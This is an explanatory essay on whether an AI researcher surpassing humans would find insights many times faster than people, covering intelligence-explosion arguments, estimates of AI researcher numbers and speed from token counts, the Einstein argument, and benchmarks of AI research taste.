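# Could the first AI researcher to surpass humans have insights at a multiple of the human rate, and what would follow for recursive improvement?

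## What is the argument that an AI researcher could have insights many times faster than people?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, speeding up the field so much that years of advances arrive within months. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War and on computers after it, sketched the idea in 1962 and named it three years later. It remained speculation for decades. Today AI companies get most of their code from their own systems, as Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and economists and AI researchers use growth models and company data to debate the explosion. Much of the debate is about whether an AI that surpasses the best human researcher would also have new ideas at many times the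 human rate, and how much that would change.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. He expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

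The version of the argument that people quote comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good held that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in a step in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that a machine that is better at design than people can design something better than the best machine people can design. If people designed it, then it can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

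This reasoning doesn't establish how long each step takes or how big it is. A line of machines that each took ten years to design a successor one per cent better would fit it, but would not be an explosion. A claim about speed therefore needs a separate argument. Chalmers distinguished growth in intelligence from growth in speed and from growth in the number of artificial researchers. For speed, he quoted a 1996 argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and AIs do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physics would stop this well short of infinity, and Yudkowsky no longer endorses the argument, but it illustrates how progress could accelerate itself.

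### What an AI researcher would be speeding up

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. A training run sets those values by feeding the network data (text, code, records of its own attempts at problems) and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its output. The largest runs can take three months or more.

Developers can improve an AI system by using more computing power, by finding or generating better data, or by improving the algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the procedure for training it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a given level of performance needs about a third of the computation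 it needed a year earlier. Together, these multiply to roughly a tenfold gain each year.

New ideas mainly affect the algorithms and the data. Some of the best have been very simple. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness* (2024), is the fullest popular statement of the modern argument. It gives the example of residual connections, in which each layer of the network adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input, as earlier designs did.

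Researchers can rarely tell just by thinking whether such a change will help. They train one small network with it and another without it, compare the two, and extrapolate to the size they care about. The original Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, took a few days to train on eight chips. Small tests can mislead, though, and some changes help only at large scale. So every developer uses part of its computing power for experiments, and this experiment compute is separate from whatever it would use to run AI researchers.

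Aschenbrenner describes an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, coming up with ideas, coding experiments to test them, interpreting the results and starting again. All of that happens on a computer, which is one reason to expect AI to automate it before laboratory chemistry. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, but must wait years for factories to produce improved chips. For that reason, most of the debate concerns software.

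### The argument in five steps

Put as premises, the modern argument runs:

1. An AI system comes to do AI research better than the best human researcher.
2. Its developers can run it faster than a human thinks, and in many copies.
3. It therefore finds insights at a multiple of the human rate.
4. Those insights make AI systems better, including better at AI research.
5. So the rate itself rises, and the cycle repeats.

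In this argument, an insight is a new idea that, once tested, makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train or run. The insight rate is the number of insights found per unit of calendar time. The "human rate" is the rate of today's whole human research workforce, unless someone specifies a single researcher instead. Reaching a thousand times one researcher's rate would be a much smaller achievement than reaching a thousand times the whole workforce's rate.

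AI systems so far meet only parts of premise 1. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 publication by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remain in deciding which goals are worth pursuing, which researchers call research taste.

In support of premise 2, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such a company now employs thousands. Some writers include speed and copies in the definition of the system. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects sixty years of these definitions, including the "superhuman AI researcher" of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a system that does the best human AI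 researcher's job faster and cheaply enough for its owner to run many copies. A later version from the same group specifies thirty times the speed and thirty times as many agents. Defining the system this way is convenient for forecasting, but it makes premise 2 true by definition, and a forecast of when such a system will arrive is then partly a forecast about hardware.

The "therefore" in premise 3 needs scrutiny. Thirty times as many agents working at thirty times the speed do 900 times as much thinking, but that doesn't establish whether they have 900 times as many insights, thirty times as many, or only three times as many.

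### More ideas, faster progress, accelerating progress

Supporters and critics of the argument both tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that AI would produce more ideas per year. A stronger one is that AI itself would improve faster, as measured by the progress multiplier (how many times faster AI improves with AI researchers than with humans alone). The strongest is that progress would keep accelerating, with each gain bringing the next one sooner.

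A laboratory could have many more insights without making faster progress. In a hypothetical example, its staff think of 200 ideas a year, one in ten of which would work, and it has enough compute for experiments to test them all. Twenty improvements go into the next model. AI researchers then produce 2,000 ideas a year of the same average quality, which include 200 insights that would work. But the laboratory can still test only 200 ideas, and if it picks them no better than before, 20 improvements go into the next model. The insight rate has risen tenfold, but the progress multiplier is one. If the AI could also pick candidates of which half would work, 100 improvements would get through and the multiplier would be about five.

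Something like this is already happening on a small scale. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with highly capable models, have produced far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, and that AI now writes so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck. Even enthusiasts expect progress to speed up far less than research effort grows. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects roughly a million times more research effort to make algorithmic progress about ten times as fast, and he considers that estimate conservative.

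Even without bottlenecks, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would not quite double the pace of overall progress if hardware kept growing as before. On the figures from Genewein and colleagues, algorithms contribute a factor of three to a total yearly gain of about eleven before rounding. If AI researchers made three years of algorithmic progress in one, the factor of three would become 27 and the total about a hundred, slightly less than two ordinary years' growth.

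Faster progress also need not keep accelerating. In recursive improvement, or recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found people using the term for any such feedback, for fully autonomous development, and for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The broad sense is more useful because it leaves the outcome open. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term that way, and includes cases where the loop only multiplies the speed of progress or where the gains soon dwindle. Better chips, for example, have long helped engineers to design better chips without causing an explosion.

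Current evidence fits the modest reading, but only just. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the arrival of coding agents, the figure has been around 9%. By that estimate, AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough to sustain the acceleration. The estimate is rough and relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, and the 9% figure seems to be rising.

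"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is a property of equations; Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues define it more practically, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It seems that a single big jump could meet this definition. Aschenbrenner thinks the one-time boost in research effort would be so large that it would probably carry progress a long way, even though it could not sustain itself forever. But Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone.

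### Where the argument could fail

Many copies of an AI researcher will produce many insights only if the copies have different ideas. Advocates usually list sameness as a strength, because a developer can train one AI researcher, copy it, and let the copies share everything they learn. Good saw the same advantage in 1962 and remarked that, with tight enough communication, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". But if a million copies amount to one machine, they may all have the same ideas. The later *AI 2027* definition rules this out by requiring enough diversity of expertise to stand in for top researchers with complementary skills, but it leaves open whether real copies would meet that requirement.

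Counting insights also assumes that they are roughly similar in size. If most gains come from small improvements, a tenfold insight rate has a fairly definite meaning. But if a few large ideas account for most progress, a thousand small insights could matter less than one large one. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait just as long for the same training job to finish. Chan and colleagues offer the intuition that a tenfold increase in the number or speed of researchers should matter, because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. They are surely right about the slowdown, but it doesn't follow that an increase would matter too. A laboratory that lost nine tenths of its staff would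 leave computers idle, whereas with ten times the staff, researchers would have to queue for computers.

The last assumption concerns the supply of ideas. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour as the easy discoveries ran out. If AI research follows this pattern, each generation of AI researchers will be better than the last but will face harder problems, and the rate of insight will rise only if ability grows faster than difficulty. The returns to research effort measure this balance. Good did not account for it when he wrote "unquestionably", as Cunningham and colleagues point out. An editor of the volume that carried his 1962 essay had already made a similar point in a bracketed note, which said that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence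 would take a very long time to make headway on them.

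## How much faster could it be through speed and number of copies?

An AI researcher no cleverer than the best human could out-think a human laboratory through speed and number of copies. Hardware sets both, so people can estimate them before such a system exists. The estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because people disagree about how much text a machine has to write to match a day of a researcher's thinking.

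### Counting the copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. A model reasons by writing tokens to itself, so the number of tokens a company's chips can generate in a day limits how much AI thinking it can have. Chan and colleagues convert that limit into a number of researchers:

1. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute (computing power for running finished models, as opposed to training new ones) to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion.
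2. On a benchmark of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, models wrote 5×10^5 tokens on average, or half a million, in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues take this as the number of tokens in one researcher-day.
3. Ten trillion divided by half a million is 2×10^7, or 20 million researchers.

They allow for step 2 to be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The workforce would be 200 million at 50,000 tokens per researcher-day, and two million at five million tokens.

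Ten trillion tokens a day is the better supported of the two inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reached a similar number in two ways in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, the 2025 calculation whose method Chan and colleagues follow. It first used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's inference hardware was equivalent to about 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also estimated about 20 trillion from usage, by taking some four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each and adding a quarter for software that calls the model directly.

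The number of tokens in a researcher-day is much harder to estimate. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could have run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5, the model Epoch was considering, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could have run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches and got a median of seven million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

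Situational Awareness forecast in 2024 that a leading company would be able to run 100 million researcher-equivalents by about 2027, five times the central figure from Chan and colleagues. The gap comes mainly from Aschenbrenner's assumption that a person thinks at only 100 tokens a minute. With half the chips set aside for experiments, his forecast leaves about 12 trillion tokens a day, close to the ten trillion above. At half a million tokens per researcher-day, that would support 24 million researchers.

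The numbers are larger still for the whole industry. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected chip production through 2027 from shipments of the memory the chips need, and concluded that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Running nonstop, the agents would supply as many weekly hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This comparison avoids the question of tokens by treating an hour of a running agent as an hour of human work, which could overstate or understate how much work the agents would do.

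### What would shrink the workforce

The RE-Bench figure measures how much the models wrote during their runs. It doesn't show that a model that writes half a million tokens has done a day of expert work. To equate the two, Chan and colleagues assume that a model does expert-level work at today's running costs.

The first expert-level system may well cost more to run than today's systems. How much this matters depends on how long the extra cost lasts. Roodman estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the first such system costs 13 times as much to run as today's, the workforce would start at about 1.5 million instead of 20 million, and the same spending would buy the full 20 million a year later if the trend holds. Developers are also adding hardware. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew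 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

To reach 20 million, the company would also have to give all of its inference compute to research and turn away every customer. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so turning customers away would be expensive. If the company kept nine tenths of its capacity for customers, it would have two million researcher-equivalents.

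The estimate also leaves out the tokens that models read. In the RE-Bench runs, according to figures quoted in *Compute as People*, models read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000. Reading a token takes much less compute than writing one, especially when the model has already processed the same text, but reading 58 times as many tokens could still use a good share of the hardware. *Compute as People* avoids this problem by using prices, and finds that half an hour on an H100 chip buys about an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, Epoch's 480,000 chips running day and night would match roughly three million people working eight-hour days, which is within the range that Chan and colleagues give, but near the bottom.

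Longer reasoning could cut the number further. The number of researchers is inversely proportional to the tokens each one uses per day, so if a system had to reason ten times as long as the RE-Bench models, there would be two million researchers instead of 20 million. A tenfold increase is plausible, since the top of Epoch's range for GPT-5 is eight million tokens per working day, which would leave 1.25 million researchers. That figure for tokens is already above the highest value Chan and colleagues consider. If reasoning took a hundred times as long, there would be 200,000 researchers.

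Even that is far more than the thousands of researchers a leading company employs. The AI workforce would fall to 5,000 only if a researcher-day took two billion tokens, or 4,000 times the RE-Bench figure. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that copies of an expert-level AI would greatly outnumber human researchers, at least if the company gives a large part of its hardware to research, though the specific figure of 20 million is unreliable.

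### Why a faster researcher differs from more researchers

An AI wouldn't think millions of times faster than a person, even though transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most some hundreds of times. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why. To write one token, a language model puts the text so far through all its layers in order, a process called a forward pass. Each token depends on all those before it, so the model can't begin the next token until it has finished this one. In the post's illustrative calculation, each pass has about 200 large matrix multiplications, done one after another at 100 microseconds each. A pass then takes 20 milliseconds, so the model can write only 50 tokens a second in sequence.

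The same hardware can process many other conversations during those 20 milliseconds, which is how one company can generate more than 100 million tokens a second in total. This doesn't make any single conversation faster. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt points out in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* that if each pass takes one second, running 1,000 of them in parallel still takes one second, not a millisecond.

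Suppose a result needs 1,000 days of human thought, with each day's work building on the day before. 900 copies of a researcher, all thinking at human speed, still need 1,000 days. One copy that thinks 30 times as fast needs about 33 days. If the problem instead splits into 900 independent parts, the 900 copies finish in just over a day, and the single fast researcher still takes about 33 days.

For the same total amount of thinking, more speed is better than more copies. One fast researcher can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible.

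### How fast is fast?

Several sources assume or predict that AI researchers will think between 30 and about 100 times as fast as humans. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models an AI company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed. One of the paper's illustrations starts from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, also thinking at 30 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company at the end of 2027 will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Aschenbrenner expects about 100 times human speed, and people in online debates use the same figure for the serial speed-up alone, before counting the many copies running in parallel.

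Current systems are slower than most of these figures suggest. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* is a hardware benchmark in which simulated agents replay real coding sessions, with contexts that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, lists speed tiers of 30, 100 and 300 tokens per second per agent for the benchmark's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. How these speeds compare with a human's depends on how many tokens a person's thinking is worth, so the table divides each tier by the human rates implied by four of the estimates.

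| Estimate | Implied human rate (tokens per second) | AI at 30 tokens/s | AI at 100 tokens/s | AI at 300 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 1.7 | 18× | 60× | 180× |
| Epoch AI, from thinking speed | 8.3 | 3.6× | 12× | 36× |
| AI 2027 | about 13 | 2.3× | 7.5× | 23× |
| Chan and colleagues | 17 | 1.7× | 5.8× | 17× |

These multiples are for working hours. An AI that never stops gains another factor of three over someone who works eight hours a day.

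Thirty times human speed is therefore within reach of present hardware under Epoch's conversion, but not quite under the one that Chan and colleagues use. A hundredfold speed-up would take about 830 tokens a second under Epoch's conversion and 1,700 under Chan and colleagues', both well above the benchmark's fastest tier. Aschenbrenner's hundredfold speed-up looks easy mainly because he assumes that people think slowly.

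Longer reasoning could make each AI researcher slower than a person while still leaving the company with a very large number of them. If a day's research takes 50 million tokens, a hundred times the RE-Bench figure, the company still has the equivalent of 200,000 researchers. But an AI that writes those tokens one after another, at 100 a second, needs nearly six days to do what a person does in one.

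Developers can raise the speed. *LLMs can be faster* suggests shortening a model's reasoning by cutting unneeded branches and using terser wording, letting it stop a forward pass early when a token is easy, and shrinking the network. It also suggests running several short chains of reasoning at once and keeping the best, which uses extra copies to save time. AI researchers would themselves be looking for algorithmic improvements like these, so the speed could be higher a year into the process than at the start.

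### Trading copies for speed

On fixed hardware, a company can't maximize both the number of copies and their speed. A chip works most efficiently when it processes many conversations in one batch, but each conversation then runs more slowly. Spreading one forward pass over many chips makes it faster but leaves each chip idle much of the time. Steinhardt considers a case where a company uses only 5% of each chip's capacity to gain speed. AA-AgentPerf shows the same trade-off by plotting how many agents a megawatt can support against how fast they run.

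Better hardware eases the trade-off between speed and number of copies. NVIDIA reports 61,400 concurrent agents per megawatt for its GB300 system, compared with 2,600 for the older H200. Customers can use such a gain to run more agents, run them faster, or do some of both.

Aschenbrenner cites a rule of thumb from Steinhardt that a company can replace k³ parallel copies with one copy that runs k² times as fast. For k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, so the total amount of thinking falls by a factor of five. In general, total thinking falls by a factor equal to the square root of the speed-up. Suppose 3.9 million copies each generate 30 tokens a second, for a total of ten trillion tokens a day. Under this rule, making the copies ten times as fast would leave about 120,000 of them and reduce the workforce from 20 million researcher-equivalents to about six million.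 A company might well accept that reduction if much of its research consists of long chains of dependent steps.

Aschenbrenner seems to make a mistake in applying the rule. He starts with 100 million researcher-equivalents, supposes that each copy runs at five times human speed, and trades down to about a million copies at a hundred times human speed. That leaves the total at 100 million, whereas the rule implies that it should fall fivefold. The mistake appears to arise because the 100 million measured total thinking, which already included the fivefold speed. It corresponds to 20 million copies, which the rule turns into about 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed.

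The figure of 20 million from Chan and colleagues already includes speed, so multiplying it by a speed-up would repeat the mistake of counting speed twice. Ten trillion tokens a day is about 116 million a second, enough to run about 1.2 million copies at once at 100 tokens a second each. Each copy does about 17 researcher-days of thinking a day, which brings the total to about 20 million researcher-days a day.

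### What the product measures

When the number of copies and their speed are separate figures, they can be multiplied. Forethought's 30,000 top experts at 30 times human speed do as much thinking as 900,000 people, and AI 2027's million copies at 50 times human speed do as much as 50 million.

Each product is an upper bound on the thinking done, because reaching it would require every copy to be busy all the time. A copy that spends nine tenths of its day waiting for a training job does a tenth of the thinking it would do if it were never idle.

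The number of insights can fall further short, depending on how the thinking is divided. If 900 copies run at human speed, many of them may have the same idea. One copy running at 900 times human speed may complete a long chain of reasoning and reach a result that none of the 900 would have had time to reach.

The bound also holds only if the quality of thinking stays the same. Chan and colleagues write that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, an AI that is better than the best human could find things that no number of ordinary researchers would, and counting tokens wouldn't measure that advantage.

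## Would a small advantage over the best human researcher yield many more insights?

A single AI researcher that thinks at human speed and is slightly better than the best human in its field could have more insights than that human only through the quality of its thinking. Some people still expect a large increase, and they most often cite Albert Einstein as evidence.

### The argument from Einstein's 1905

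In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid), introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong under the pseudonym Towards Keeperhood, builds an argument on that year. One commenter set out its logic roughly like this:

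1. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the cleverest person alive is probably only slightly cleverer than the next few.
2. Einstein nevertheless achieved far more than other leading physicists.
3. So near the top of the human range, a slight gain in intelligence brings a large gain in discoveries.

An AI slightly cleverer than Einstein might then outdo him by as much as he outdid his colleagues. Towards Keeperhood adds that Einstein's brain had the same basic design as a physics professor's and didn't need three times the training. A small change to an AI's design might therefore be enough to produce a lead that large, even if the AI never worked on improving itself.

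Other commenters doubted that Einstein's advantage was small. Nobody has good grounds for assuming that the bell curve holds at its extreme. One commenter thought that Einstein's raw brainpower was not much above the average physicist's, and that he stood out because he thought of theories that nobody else did. If so, he may have been far ahead in the ability that mattered, in which case his example would show only that a large advantage can bring large results.

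The inference from human brains to AI is also shaky. Humans faced little evolutionary pressure to be good at abstract physics, so a small variation in one brain could release a lot of unused ability. Developers already tune their models for abstract reasoning, so a small change to a model would probably release less.

### How unequal is scientific output?

Scientists differ enormously in output. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted publications by chemists and physicists, and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 had two and about one had ten. Paper counts don't measure insights, though, and in AI research a person's best work may matter more than their total output. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher can have tens of failed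 projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. This is his own impression, and he gives no data for it.

Research output can be very unequal even without a threshold near genius. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, such as finding a good problem and knowing when to stop, and that their effects multiply. Someone 50% better at all eight would publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸). By the same formula, an AI 5% better than the best human at each would produce about one and a half times as much, and one 10% better about twice as much. These gains are useful, but much smaller than the Einstein argument implies.

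Luck also widens the gaps. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. Their model multiplies a stable personal factor by luck drawn afresh for each paper. People cite Einstein as an example because of what he did in 1905, so his record probably reflects good luck and good timing as well as ability.

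Einstein also sped up physics less than his discoveries suggest, because others were close behind on some of them. Marian Smoluchowski published his own theory of Brownian motion in 1906, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity. Others were further from the idea of light quanta. Max Planck had used quantised energy in a formula without recognising what it implied, and most physicists resisted Einstein's idea until the 1920s. Einstein may have brought some discoveries forward by only a year or so and others by a decade or more.

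The strongest objection is that the advantage comes from relative position. At any level of ability, whoever is slightly ahead of everyone else gets to make all the discoveries just beyond everyone else's reach. Another commenter added that if a mind like Einstein's were enough, the decades since should have brought many more years like his 1905, so the easy discoveries have probably been made.

### A burst or a lasting multiple

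A slight lead over the best human researchers could produce a large but temporary jump in insights. Suppose that 100 new insights come within reach of a field's best researchers each year, and they find them all promptly. An AI whose reach extends 1% further could find 101 a year. Suppose also that one insight a year has stayed just out of human reach for the past 50 years, leaving a backlog of 50 that the AI can find. If it clears the backlog in its first year, the field gets 151 insights that year and 101 the next.

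In general, if the AI extends the field's reach by a fraction ε, the backlog is T years deep and the AI clears it in τ years, then:

- during the burst, the field's insight rate is 1 + ε(1 + T/τ) times the old rate;
- afterwards, it is 1 + ε times the old rate.

The AI's own record would look spectacular and would exaggerate how much it sped up the field. If 1,000 people share the original 100 insights a year, each finds one every ten years on average. The AI finds 51 in its first year, 510 times as many as the average researcher, but the field as a whole moves only 50% faster, and only for that year.

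The backlog may be smaller in AI research than it was in physics, because many ideas about neural networks became testable only when computing power grew. If the backlog covers ten years instead of 50, the first year brings 111 insights.

The burst could last if insights open the way to others. If every two insights bring one more within reach on average, the original 50 become 100. If each brings at least one more, the supply doesn't run out. The burst could also last if better AIs keep arriving. A new system each year, each reaching another 1% further into a backlog that had built up for just as long, would keep the field at about 150 insights a year. A new system every three months would keep it at about 300. A series of bursts can therefore look like a lasting multiple, but only while each new system reaches further than the last.

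Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, work out a similar pattern for AI agents that can't yet reach everything people can. They treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while agents pick faster but reach only the lower ones:

apples remaining = h·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here h is the share of apples that the agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose the agents can reach half the apples. If the agent budget is large enough for them to pick 95% of that half, they pick about 48% of all the apples, and spending the same amount again adds only about 2% more. Progress then returns to the human pace until there are agents that can reach higher.

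Cunningham and Shetty give the example of an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Over about two days, his agent tried some 700 changes to the code for training a small language model and found about 20 that worked together, which cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. From a loose reading of the evidence in early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that one agent's improvements were worth between a week and a month of professional work. A second run would not have doubled that value.

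An AI better than every human is the opposite case. People have already found many of the easier insights, and only the AI can find those too hard for any human. It would have many insights at first, but the model gives no reason to expect as many every year.

### Putting a number on research taste

To sustain insights at a multiple of the human rate, an AI would have to get more out of every experiment, including experiments on problems that people can also solve. Much of that ability is research taste. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, defines taste as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Its developers expect taste to drive any intelligence explosion that comes from software alone, because faster coding helps less and less once compute for experiments is scarce.

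The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. A top researcher, three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. Each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 1.55. An AI one standard deviation better than the best human would get 1.55 times as much from each experiment, and an AI a tenth of a standard deviation better would get about 4% more. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much as the median researcher, although in the model gains shrink as taste approaches an assumed limit. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds so far beyond human experience.

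The Einstein argument works only if the factor grows towards the top of the human range. The answers of 12 people in the developers' survey imply about the same gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. Twelve opinions are weak evidence, but they don't support a sudden jump.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, converts researcher quality into an equivalent number of researchers. In his illustration, making researchers one standard deviation more productive is worth as much as tripling their number, and either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumes that every further standard deviation has the same effect. He accepts that no number of average researchers could match a super-genius, so the "extra researchers" are just a way to express quality as a quantity.

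Davidson also estimates how much faster research would go with better training. He measures training in effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His median assumptions imply that ten times as much effective compute makes research four times as fast. He checked this with a second method, which gave only 2.2 times. It combined a survey that asked AI company researchers about replacing median researchers with top ones, and an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much effective compute separates a weaker human expert from a stronger one. Doubling effective compute would make research about 1.5 times as fast by the first method and 1.3 times by the second.

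Davidson concluded that he may have given quality too much weight. But he also thinks the returns to quality could be larger above the human range, because the most intelligent researcher finds ideas that nobody else could have found first. On the backlog model, that advantage is largely temporary. Comparing the best human with the tenth-best would therefore partly measure the temporary burst of insights, and forecasters who extend the result indefinitely would overestimate later gains.

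### What tests of AI taste have found

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared AI with experts on part of this skill. They gave a system pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, while frontier models without this training did no better than guessing.

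On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, the system answered 29 correctly (64.4%), compared with 22 (48.9%) for the majority vote of five experts. Picking the most accurate expert on each topic in hindsight would have given 27, so the system's lead over the best people was small. It also got 21 of 33 right on unpublished ideas, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that cheaper models can learn to do this as well as frontier models or better.

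Choosing better between two ideas can't raise the insight rate very far. A laboratory that picks at random tests the better idea half the time, so perfect judgement would only double how often it does so. With 77% accuracy, it would test the better idea about 1.5 times as often as it would by picking at random. Larger gains would have to come from choosing well among many ideas, or from having better ones.

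*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested taste over a whole research project. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research, each with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same AI coder carried out the work for all of them. For each problem, *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt.

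The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' score with less than half as much experiment compute (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). But when it used the whole budget, its improvement over a naive solution was only 1.14 times the experts'. This is the closest thing yet to a direct test of the Einstein argument. The AI progressed much faster towards results that people could also reach, but its final results were only slightly better. The compute multiplier has also grown faster, doubling every three months since December 2025, while final performance has doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

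This comparison may overstate or understate the model's advantage over the best human researcher. Some problems had only two human attempts, so the better one may be well below what the world's best researcher could do. The problems also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. The comparison may understate the advantage because a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, so the model could have done far more thinking for the same money.

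None of the 540 classified AI solutions contained a component new to the literature. This is weak evidence about whether AI can invent, because none of the human solutions contained one either. A 40-hour contest to improve a score mostly rewards combining known methods well.

TasteVal also sets the problems in advance, and choosing the problem may be the most valuable part of taste. Tests of that choice usually compare AI with human opinion, and AI does worse on them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings and finds no correlation above 0.35 on any dimension. *IdeaTaste*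 (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers researchers later published. The proposals matched the papers more closely in general direction than in concrete approach.

These tests can show that AI lacks human taste, but not that its taste is better. A model would lose marks for correctly seeing promise in an idea that most experts dismissed, as Einstein would have for proposing light quanta.

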